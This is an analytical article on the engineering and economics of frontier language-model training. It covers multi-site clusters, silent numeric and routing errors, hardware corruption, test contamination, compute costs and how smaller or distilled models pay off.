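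Half a millisecond is much shorter than a 20-second training step, so distance alone does not rule out exchanging corrections once per step. Distance becomes a serious problem when chips have to exchange many small messages in sequence, or when the connection can't carry enough data. Google's approach reduces the load on the connection by exchanging changes less often. OpenAI also used several clusters for GPT-4.5, so multi-site pretraining is possible, but it requires a suitable network and software that can hide the delays.

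SpaceX apparently lacked this for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The company had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and planned to train its most advanced models on a cluster joining Colossus 1 to two other campuses. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had run into network delays between the sites, which are more than ten miles apart, and had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, takes this to mean that SpaceX did not simply have capacity to spare.

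A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), adds that the ageing network made the delays worse. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, while the two newer sites used more uniform hardware. In a synchronous run, the fast chips wait for the slow ones. For example, if half the chips are twice as fast as the others and all get equal work, the cluster loses a third of its potential speed. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but that makes the system harder to build and repair.

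Mixed chips are less of a problem for inference, because separate machines can answer separate requests without waiting for each other. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference.

The case does not prove that Colossus 1 was useless for training, since Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and the difficulty was connecting it to the other sites. SpaceX also had a strong financial reason to rent it out. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November 2026 SpaceX was getting more than half its income from renting out computing power.

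### Whether failures make the model worse

Most of these problems waste a company's time and money without making its model worse. If a checkpoint is sound, the restarted job continues from the same parameters and the same place in the data. At the price Anthropic pays, 100,000 GPUs cost about $385 million a month. Raising their effective training time from 44% to 80% would save about $140 million of that.

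Failures can affect quality if a deadline forces the company to train for fewer steps. Suppose the tenfold run in the earlier scaling example lost half its compute to failures. If the company knew early enough to choose a smaller model and less data, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the loss would fall by 0.021 nats instead of 0.028, which would reduce the expected improvement by only about a quarter. Extending the run would preserve the whole improvement, but a competitor might release a better model first.

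Hardware failures that stop a run are therefore a poor explanation for a large model that finished training and still disappointed, unless the company cut the run short. Meta used about 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth, and a recurring Meta job of roughly that size had an effective training time of 95% to 97%. If Behemoth's run was similar, interruptions can explain very little of its trouble. That figure doesn't cover errors that the system failed to notice.

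## Errors that damage a model without stopping the run

When a fault stops a run, the company loses time but knows about the fault. Other faults let the run continue while the model learns from slightly wrong numbers, or from information it won't have when people use it. The training loss may rise a little, stay the same or even fall.

Companies seldom publish these mistakes, so much of the evidence about famous models is second-hand. In *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, a set of flashcards, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that GPT-4 lost small numbers while adding in a 16-bit format, Llama 4 used a risky way of assigning tokens to experts, and Google's Gemini 2 Pro dropped tokens. He heard this from someone he does not name, so the claims about these models are hearsay. The errors themselves are real, however, and researchers have measured the first two in published experiments.

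### Sums that stop growing

After each batch, the chips add up the corrections they have calculated, called gradients. According to the flashcards, GPT-4's training did this in FP16, a 16-bit number format. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers it can represent grows with their size. The gap is 1 between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 between 2,048 and 4,096.

Suppose a program starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times. The total is correct up to 2,048, because the format can represent every whole number up to that point. The next total should be 2,049, which is halfway between the two nearest available numbers, 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 2,048. Every later addition also rounds back to 2,048, so the final total is 2,048 instead of 10,000. If a cluster added equal contributions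 from its chips one at a time, the sum would be right with 1,000 chips and badly wrong with 10,000, so a small test would not reveal the mistake.

*Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation* (Mikaitis and Woolfenden, 2026) gives the general rule that a number added to a running total is lost if it is less than half the gap between adjacent representable numbers at that total's size. At a total of 100, for example, FP16 loses anything below 1/32. Real gradients are both positive and negative, so the total grows more slowly, but the smallest gradients are still lost first.

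Errors like this do more harm than random noise because they all point in the same direction. Ten thousand random errors of equal size mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100 times one error (the square root of 10,000). If they all point in the same direction, the total is 10,000 times one error.

The problem was already familiar when *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) described two remedies. One is to add in chunks. Adding the ones in groups of 100 and then adding the 100 subtotals gives 9,936 in FP16, an error of only 0.6%. The other is stochastic rounding, which rounds 2,049 up to 2,050 half the time and down to 2,048 half the time, so the total is right on average. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) tested this on sums of up to 6,000 random numbers in FP16. Ordinary rounding was more accurate for short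 sums but less accurate once the total was so large that new numbers were rounded away. A simpler solution is to add in 32 bits, where a sum of ones keeps growing until about 16.8 million.

The best published evidence that biased rounding can ruin a run comes from a small model. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a failure that people training a version of GPT-2 had reported for more than two years. Training went normally for several thousand steps, and then the loss exploded. The model used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant bits but covers a much wider range than FP16.

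Qiu and Yao replayed the same batches each time while changing one part of the calculation. They traced the failure to attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, in one of the 12 layers. Rounding there was slightly biased, and the resulting errors changed the parameters in much the same direction at every training step. A small change that reduced the bias kept training stable. Calculating the attention output in 32 bits also worked, even with everything else in BF16.

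### Routing that lets the model see ahead

In a mixture of experts, a router scores each token for each expert. Under token choice, each token goes to the expert or experts for which it scores highest. Under expert choice, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. The table shows a layer with two experts, A and B, processing the sentence "The bank raised rates". Under expert choice, each expert in this layer takes two tokens.

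| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Token choice | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | B |
| bank | 0.7 | 0.3 | A | B |
| raised | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |
| rates | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | A |

Token choice sends every token to expert A, which leaves expert B untrained and the chips that hold it idle. Engineers find expert choice attractive because it divides the work evenly.

In the sentence "The bank looked muddy", "looked" might score 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and "muddy" 0.1 and 0.9. Expert A would then take "The" and "bank". The text up to "bank" is the same in both sentences, but the words after it change which expert "bank" goes to. In training, the model can learn that when "bank" goes to B, the next word probably has to do with money. When the model generates text, the next word doesn't exist yet, so the routing can't provide the clue the model learned to use.

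Token dropping can cause the same problem under token choice. To save memory, a program may limit how many tokens an expert accepts. If expert A has a limit of three and drops the token with the lowest score, it drops "The" from the first sentence because "rates", three words later, scored higher. In the second sentence, A receives only two tokens and keeps "The". Dropping the last tokens to arrive instead would avoid the leak within a sentence.

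These leaks are hard to notice because they make the model look better. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that they lower the loss on both training and test text, and that the damage appears only when the model generates its own text. Engineers can routinely check for a leak by changing the later tokens in a passage and seeing whether the predictions for the earlier ones change.

Researchers disagree about how much information leaks. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a DeepSeek paper, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) calculated that expert choice could in theory leak more than 50 bits per token in a model with nine mixture-of-experts layers and 16 experts. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. They also trained a model with 2 billion parameters, and its loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%, when the experts chose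 from 512 tokens at a time. Shuffling the tokens first removed this drop.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, showed that leaking so much would require infinitely precise numbers. Later tokens influence earlier ones only through each expert's cutoff, the lowest score it accepts. A 16-bit cutoff can carry at most 16 bits, however many tokens it applies to. In DeepSeek's example, the cutoffs of all the experts together can carry at most 2,304 bits, which is 4.5 bits per token in a pool of 512 tokens and 0.04 in a pool of 65,536.

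Their experiments also suggest that pool size matters a great deal. With pools of about 2,000 tokens, a small model had a loss of 2.874 nats in training but 2.910 in tests where it couldn't look ahead. With pools of about 512,000 tokens, the losses were 2.840 and 2.843. Sun and colleagues attribute the first gap to unstable cutoffs in small pools rather than to leaked information. Whatever the cause, that gap of 0.036 nats is larger than the 0.028 improvement that the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts from ten times the compute.

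Expert choice therefore doesn't necessarily damage a model, and the rumour about Llama 4 is less convincing because nobody outside Meta knows the size of its pools. Switching routing methods may itself do damage, and *Meta Superintelligence* reports that Meta changed Behemoth's routing partway through the run.

Both research teams published alternatives that use only past information. Wang and colleagues kept token choice but lowered the scores of experts that had received too many tokens in the previous batch. Their 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.92, against 7.97 with the usual way of balancing experts. Sun and colleagues gave each expert a cutoff based on earlier batches and used the same cutoff in training and in use. Their larger model, with 2.4 billion parameters, had a loss 0.067 nats lower than that of ordinary token choice.

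### A bug in the code and a leak in the test

OpenAI's engineers have spoken openly about a bug in torch.sum, the function for adding numbers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of a discussion that OpenAI recorded, describes a run with several unsolved problems that seemed unrelated. The bug was the cause, though it got the fewest votes when the team voted on the likely explanation.

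OpenAI used its own code for most calculations and relied on PyTorch's only in unusual cases. One of those cases triggered a bug in a part of torch.sum that few other users reached. The symptoms included a crash once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to blame on bad hardware. Fixing the bug cleared up all the symptoms. OpenAI found the bug during the run, so the incident is weak evidence of harm to the finished model, but it shows how long a strong team can miss a mistake in a very simple operation.

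Another mistake from GPT-4.5's development is known only second-hand. OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal code, which it believed was absent from the training data. According to Patel and colleagues, experiments for GPT-4.5 seemed to show the model getting better at generalising, but partway through the run the team realised that employees had copied parts of that code from public sources. Those parts were in the training data, and the model had memorised them.

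A leak like this can easily mislead a company about the value of scale, because larger models memorise more. Suppose that 3% of the test tokens come from public code, and that a larger model's loss on them is 1 nat lower because it has memorised them. The average loss then falls by 0.03 nats, about as much as the whole gain expected from ten times the compute. The experiment would look successful even if the larger model were no better on new code.

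In the recorded discussion, OpenAI's researchers still called their internal code the best test they had, and stressed that none of it should appear in the training data. Both this and the analysts' account could be true if OpenAI removed the copied parts, but neither source confirms that it did.

### Loss spikes and settings that don't carry over

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, after which the run may recover, get stuck or fail completely. The spike is visible, but its cause may not be, since both bad rounding and faulty hardware can produce one. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) produced spikes by injecting hardware faults into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the faults also left the parameters permanently different.

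Engineers often respond to these errors by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that about 4.5% of the steps it computed were replays or rollbacks made while debugging the model. This is a small share, but it means even a successful frontier run needed regular intervention.

Spikes were once hard to study because they appeared mostly in models too expensive to train twice. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind reproduced two kinds of instability from large models in much smaller ones by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. They found that remedies from large models worked on the small ones too. One remedy, QK normalisation, rescales the numbers that attention compares so that the results can't grow out of control. Developers of the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi have since used this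 and similar methods. Qiu and Yao regard such fixes as patches that stabilise training but leave the cause unexplained.

The learning rate is also one of the settings that a company can't simply copy from a small model to a large one, because each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs. Suppose a training step changes every weight by 0.001 in the direction that increases a unit's output, and each input is 1. With 768 inputs, the output changes by 0.77. With 12,288 inputs, it changes by 12.3, so a step that was sensible in the small model may be far too large in the big one.

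In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues published μP, a set of rules for adjusting such settings. Sun and colleagues used a mild correction of this kind, dividing learning rates by the square root of the ratio of the new width to the old. Increasing the width from 768 to 1,280 reduced the rates by a little over a fifth. Other settings may need no adjustment. Wang and colleagues' method rebalances experts at a rate they tuned on a model with 1 billion parameters, and the same value worked with 3 billion. But a threefold increase is a weak test for a company that plans to extrapolate much further.

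A badly chosen setting can leave a model with a higher loss without causing any visible failure. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before the run and tested whether each improvement would last at larger scale. Even so, according to Deciphr AI, the team was surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled.

### Chips that give wrong answers

A damaged chip may keep running and return wrong results without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes in memory catch most faults in stored numbers, but they don't help when the arithmetic circuits produce the wrong number, as *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains.

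Google has published the most about how often hardware silently corrupts frontier training. In its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, Google's system repeated about 0.25% of steps because the results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700, not counting any errors the system missed.

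In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real faults instead of simulated ones. A cloud company lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. Some individual results were wrong by enormous factors, but the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% in any step. During pretraining, loss was almost identical on the faulty and healthy machines, even as the models' parameters drifted apart.

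A model can end up with different parameters without being worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion parameters on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy ones. Their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one task, a spike near the end of training left a model with zero accuracy, compared with 91% on a healthy machine. Other machines had spikes earlier, and their models had time to recover.

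In these tests, a single faulty machine did all the training. In a large cluster, it would contribute only a small part of each gradient, so slight errors should do less harm. The researchers saw no spikes in pretraining, although their runs may have been too short or their models too small to produce them.

Wrong answers are hard to detect. One method adds up the results of a large multiplication in two different ways and compares the totals. Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check has to ignore small differences and can miss small errors. Ma and colleagues found that this method did not detect faults reliably. They recommend keeping an extra copy of the model, using it to repeat a different part of the cluster's work at each step, and comparing the gradients.

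Altenbernd and colleagues proposed a method with less overhead, which checks for parameter updates that seem harmful and recalculates only the latest step. It worked well against the faults they injected. *TrainSDC* (2026) measures where in a model errors grow and where they fade, and bases its protection on the results.

### Whether the list of errors ever ends

Patel's unnamed source expected new problems at every new scale and thought that number formats alone offered many ways to go wrong. The source therefore doubted that a company could fix a few recurring faults and then train larger models without much trouble. However, the flashcards attribute all three of their named cases to two general faults, broken causality and bias, which gives some support to the idea that large runs fail for the same few reasons.

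The general faults seem to be few, and researchers described the known ones early. The 2018 paper on 8-bit training explained how small numbers vanish from large sums years before GPT-4, and DeepSeek warned about expert choice eight months before Meta released Llama 4. If the rumours are right, these warnings did not prevent the faults. Old faults can reappear with each new number format, routing method or cluster size, as happens with FP16 sums between 1,000 and 10,000 chips.

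Experience helps most with runs of a size that a company has already managed. OpenAI's engineers said retraining a model like GPT-4 had become much easier, but also that a large run is very unlikely to start without bugs. Google wrote in its first Gemini report that training at unprecedented scale "invariably surfaces new and interesting systems failure modes". A company's largest run will therefore probably always be riskier than its second largest.

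This matters more when the company can't spot the damage. A loss forecast as accurate as Marin's can reveal errors that make the loss worse, but it can't reveal that the model sees future tokens or has memorised part of the test, because the loss then looks as good as expected or better. A company that relies on its loss curve could finish such a run believing it had succeeded, and discover the problem only when people start using the model.

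## What a very large run costs and what else the money could buy

Even a training run that uses good text and has no faults can be a poor use of money. While a company's chips are training one very large model, the company can't use them to run experiments, improve an existing model or serve customers. The larger model also costs more to run for as long as anyone uses it.

### OpenAI's computing bill

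Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference (running finished models to produce answers). The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The R&D figure also depends on an accounting assumption. The reports give $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research computing, a cost that OpenAI spreads over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research computing cost $2 billion. If OpenAI uses four years, R&D comes to $7 billion.

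OpenAI doesn't publish what individual runs cost, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price per chip. Epoch AI gives these ranges for GPT-4.5, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 10% chance that it is above the high one. The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

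| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 GPUs | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The cost is

GPUs × days × 24 × rent per GPU-hour.

The cost comes to $130 million with all three low figures and $1.2 billion with all three high ones. Both extremes are unlikely. The geometric means of the ranges are about 63,000 GPUs, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give $390 million. If the three errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million.

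That fits a note in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, which puts the cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. The article's illustrative pretraining cost of $200 million is at the bottom of the range.

These figures cover only chip rental. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47% to 67% of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29% to 49% to R&D staff and the rest to energy. Salaries could therefore add about 40% to 100% to the hardware bill.

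### Experiments cost more than final runs

Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing bill. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

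To estimate the cost of the Chinese runs, Denain and Wu converted arithmetic into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per GPU-hour.

The estimates assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, meaning the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. With inputs this uncertain, the differences between the companies mean little. Leaving out MiniMax's video models alone would cut the company's share to about 12%.

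The low share for final runs doesn't prove that companies spend little on very large models, because Denain and Wu counted only released models. If a company spent $400 million on a run and shelved the result, they would count the money as other R&D.

Still, a disappointing final run wastes less than the total development cost suggests, since the company can reuse what it learned from its experiments. But Denain and Wu point out that a competitor behind the frontier can skip many of those experiments by copying ideas from papers and rumours, or simply by learning that something is possible. That makes it harder for the first company to earn back what it spent.

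### The bill in 2026

Computing bills have grown sharply since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of projections from December 2025.

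These are totals for whole companies. The formula above gives a rough cost for a single run. Our World in Data reported an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP of compute for GPT-6 Astra. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would take about 750 million GPU-hours and cost about $1.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute that year.

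The true cost could be very different. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* says that even Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates may be off by a factor of three either way, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per dollar than an H100, so using them would lower the cost.

Cost estimates are lower when they count energy and wear on the hardware instead of rent. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots estimates of this kind from Epoch AI. As of July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, the most expensive run on the chart had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

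Rent is the better measure for a company deciding what to do with its chips, because it is what someone else would pay to use them. Epoch AI estimates that GPU rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic's deal to rent chips from SpaceX works out to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, and at that rate GPT-4.5's 185 million GPU-hours would cost almost $1 billion. That figure is somewhat too high, since some of SpaceX's chips are newer and faster than H100s.

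### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, probably because it had a better use for the same chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that this other use was post-training.

After the new reasoning methods arrived, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, even though pretraining used about 100 times as much. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining.

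The new methods also let a company reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the illustration, the cost of reaching that performance falls from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could therefore train a model that beat GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search while spending less on pretraining.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute to give GPT-4.5 itself the new post-training. A larger model takes longer to attempt each problem in reinforcement learning, so every experiment is slower and more expensive. OpenAI would also have needed more good problems to train on, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

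OpenAI hardly had enough chips to train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. At 400 trillion FLOP per second each, 200,000 GPUs would need 145 days, and finishing in three months would take about 320,000. But according to an estimate cited by Transformer, 44% of the company's compute went to inference, which leaves the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs for all training and experiments. To finish the run in three months, OpenAI would have had to stop all other research and turn away some customers.

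This limit no longer applied by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by then, and the same three-month run would have used less than a fifth of them.

Post-training was also unlikely to stay so cheap. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use a larger training run again.

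Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and its spending figures depend on press reports of OpenAI's projections. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also covers only the final runs. OpenAI expected its R&D computing bill to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 did, even though OpenAI spent less on the final run.

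### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The figure of ten comes from an earlier study in which Epoch AI compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the ordinary model that OpenAI probably built it from. Epoch plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Similar comparisons between two versions of Anthropic's Claude ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10.

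Only about half of this gain came from training, and the rest came from letting the model think for longer before answering. If the two contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each was worth a factor of about three. Longer thinking costs money every time someone asks a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on. A company that replaces pretraining with reasoning therefore moves part of the cost from training to inference, and heavy use of the model could cancel much of the saving.

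The gain from reasoning also depends on the task. It is largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning made essentially no difference on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. GPT-4.5 was known for writing well, and if OpenAI's customers had mainly wanted better prose, the case for moving money out of pretraining would have been much weaker.

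### A larger model costs more on every answer

Reading or writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so doubling a model's active parameters doubles the arithmetic for the same answer. The chips also have to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, but one read can serve thousands of requests, so providers process requests in batches. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, chip designer Reiner Pope calculates that a provider running a model like DeepSeek's needs at least about 2,000 simultaneous requests to use its chips well. Answering one request at a time could cost a thousand times more per token. OpenAI has more than enough users to fill such batches, so GPT-4.5's high price probably reflects its size.

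According to Lockwood's notes on GPT-4.5, OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 15 times the input price and 10 times the output price of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT, which cost $5 and $15. Kahn's range of 15 to 30 times fits a cheaper version of GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 and $10.

A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would have cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1.75 cents with the GPT-4o version in Lockwood's comparison. A company sending a million such requests a month would pay $225,000 instead of $17,500. Some customers will pay that much for a model that does something the cheaper one can't, but few will pay it for slightly better answers.

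Prices include a profit margin, so we can't tell from them exactly what GPT-4.5 cost to run. But Kahn reports that it was expensive enough that OpenAI was still deciding at launch whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. OpenAI also held the model back from most subscribers until the following week because it didn't have enough computing capacity.

### Training a smaller model for longer

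Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of running the model. In 2023 Nikhil Sardana and colleagues added that cost to the calculation and concluded that a company expecting heavy use, roughly a billion requests, should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens that the model later reads and writes for users, the total compute is

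6 × N × D + 2 × N × T.

Extra training on a smaller model pays off once T is large enough. The balanced tenfold run from the scaling example has 1.29 trillion parameters and 25.8 trillion training tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half that size can reach the same loss with about 72 trillion tokens. Training it takes 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP more, but it saves 1.29 × 10^12 FLOP on every token it serves. The break-even point is

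(7.7 × 10^25) ÷ (1.29 × 10^12) ≈ 60 trillion tokens.

How soon a company reaches the break-even point depends on how much people use the model. At the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI's models reportedly generated in early 2024, it would take about 15 months. Pope guesses that a leading model now handles around 50 million tokens per second, which would shorten this to two weeks. He also reckons that chips are only about 30% as efficient at generating text as at training. The break-even point in money, rather than FLOP, would therefore come after about 18 trillion tokens, or four days at the same rate.

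The next table assumes that each model serves 200 trillion tokens, Pope's rough figure for two months of use. All three models have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training (10^26 FLOP) | Serving (10^26 FLOP) | Total (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 25.8 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 7.16 |
| 0.645 | 72 | 2.77 | 2.58 | 5.35 |
| 0.43 | 205 | 5.29 | 1.72 | 7.01 |

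The half-size model needs a quarter less compute in total than the compute-optimal one. Shrinking the model further doesn't help, because the training data it needs grows too fast. The option that needs the least total compute uses about as much for training as for serving, which matches a rule of thumb that Pope uses.

Pope applies the rule to estimate how far companies exceed Chinchilla's ratio. He assumes that a company spends similar amounts on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, which implies pretraining on very roughly as many tokens as the model later serves. His figures of 200 trillion tokens and 100 billion active parameters give 100 times the tokens Chinchilla recommends. The parameter count is a guess, and the only support for the token count is a rumour of 150 trillion that the podcast's host had heard. DeepSeek's published figures for V4 Pro are firmer evidence.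 They give 650 tokens per active parameter, about 33 times Chinchilla's 20, although Chinchilla's ratio was meant for dense models.

Serving costs therefore make a shortage of text worse. The half-size model in the table needs almost three times as much text as the compute-optimal one, and twice as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A company with many users wants a smaller model trained on more text, but a company that has run out of text can improve its model only by making it larger or by using the less reliable methods for stretching data. A larger model may reach the lower loss the company predicted but be too expensive for most customers.

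The calculation also depends on whether people use the model. Pope notes that a company may discard a new model if it turns out to be behind its rivals'. If there is a 50% chance of that, the company should expect to serve only half as many tokens, so it has less reason to pay for extra training in advance.

### How long a model has to earn its cost

A developer has to earn most of a model's revenue quickly, because other models soon offer the same ability for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) examined how the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games changed over three years. On average, the cost fell 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the cost of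 scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Suppose that a company sells the same number of answers every month and has to match the falling market price. If the price falls by a factor of F each year, everything the company will ever earn from the model equals

12 ÷ ln F

months of sales at the launch price. At 13-fold a year, that is 4.7 months. At 75-fold, it is 2.8 months. A large model is in a worse position because it costs more to run. If a model sells at first for twice its running cost, a price that falls 13-fold a year will reach that cost in a little over three months, unless the company finds ways to run the model more cheaply. Lower prices may also bring in more customers, which this simple calculation ignores.

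Other ways of measuring prices give a model much longer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, prices only halved each year. That would give a model more than 16 months' worth of launch-price sales. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. However, excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's estimated rate of decline by two thirds.

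The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye's figure matters most for customers who will switch to the cheapest model that can do a known job. Customers with hard, open-ended work may keep paying for the best model they can get, and Zhu's cost per task fits their situation better. The developer of a very large model has to find enough of these customers, which is difficult if the model isn't clearly the best at anything they need.

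Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months in which GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left about $2 billion to set against the roughly $5 billion it spent on R&D in the four months before the launch. At that rate OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover that R&D spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

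The same $2 billion would have paid for about five final runs like GPT-4.5's, so the final run is not what made GPT-5 hard to pay for. These figures also include all of OpenAI's products, and many subscribers would have kept paying without a new model, so nobody can tell how much of the money GPT-5 itself brought in. A loss on one model doesn't by itself make it a bad investment, because its research may help the next model and sales can grow fast enough to cover a much larger bill. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

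### Large models as teachers

A large model can be worth its cost even if few customers use it directly. The company can have it write training text for a smaller model, or use distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the large model's outputs. Customers then get some of the large model's ability at the smaller model's price.

Using a large model to generate training text for other models takes far less compute than serving it to customers. For the model with 1.29 trillion parameters, writing a trillion tokens of training text would take about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or a little over 1% of the compute for its training run. Serving 200 trillion tokens to users would take 200 times as much. A large model's high running cost makes it hard to sell, but matters little if the model is used mainly to teach others.

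This complicates the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. If GPT-4.5 wrote some of GPT-5's training data, then GPT-5's total compute includes part of GPT-4.5's as well as the compute used in its own training run.

A teacher still has to improve its students more than spending the same money on them directly would, for example on longer training or more reinforcement learning. That is easier when several students share the cost. If five models learn from a teacher that cost $390 million, it only has to improve each one more than $78 million of direct spending would.

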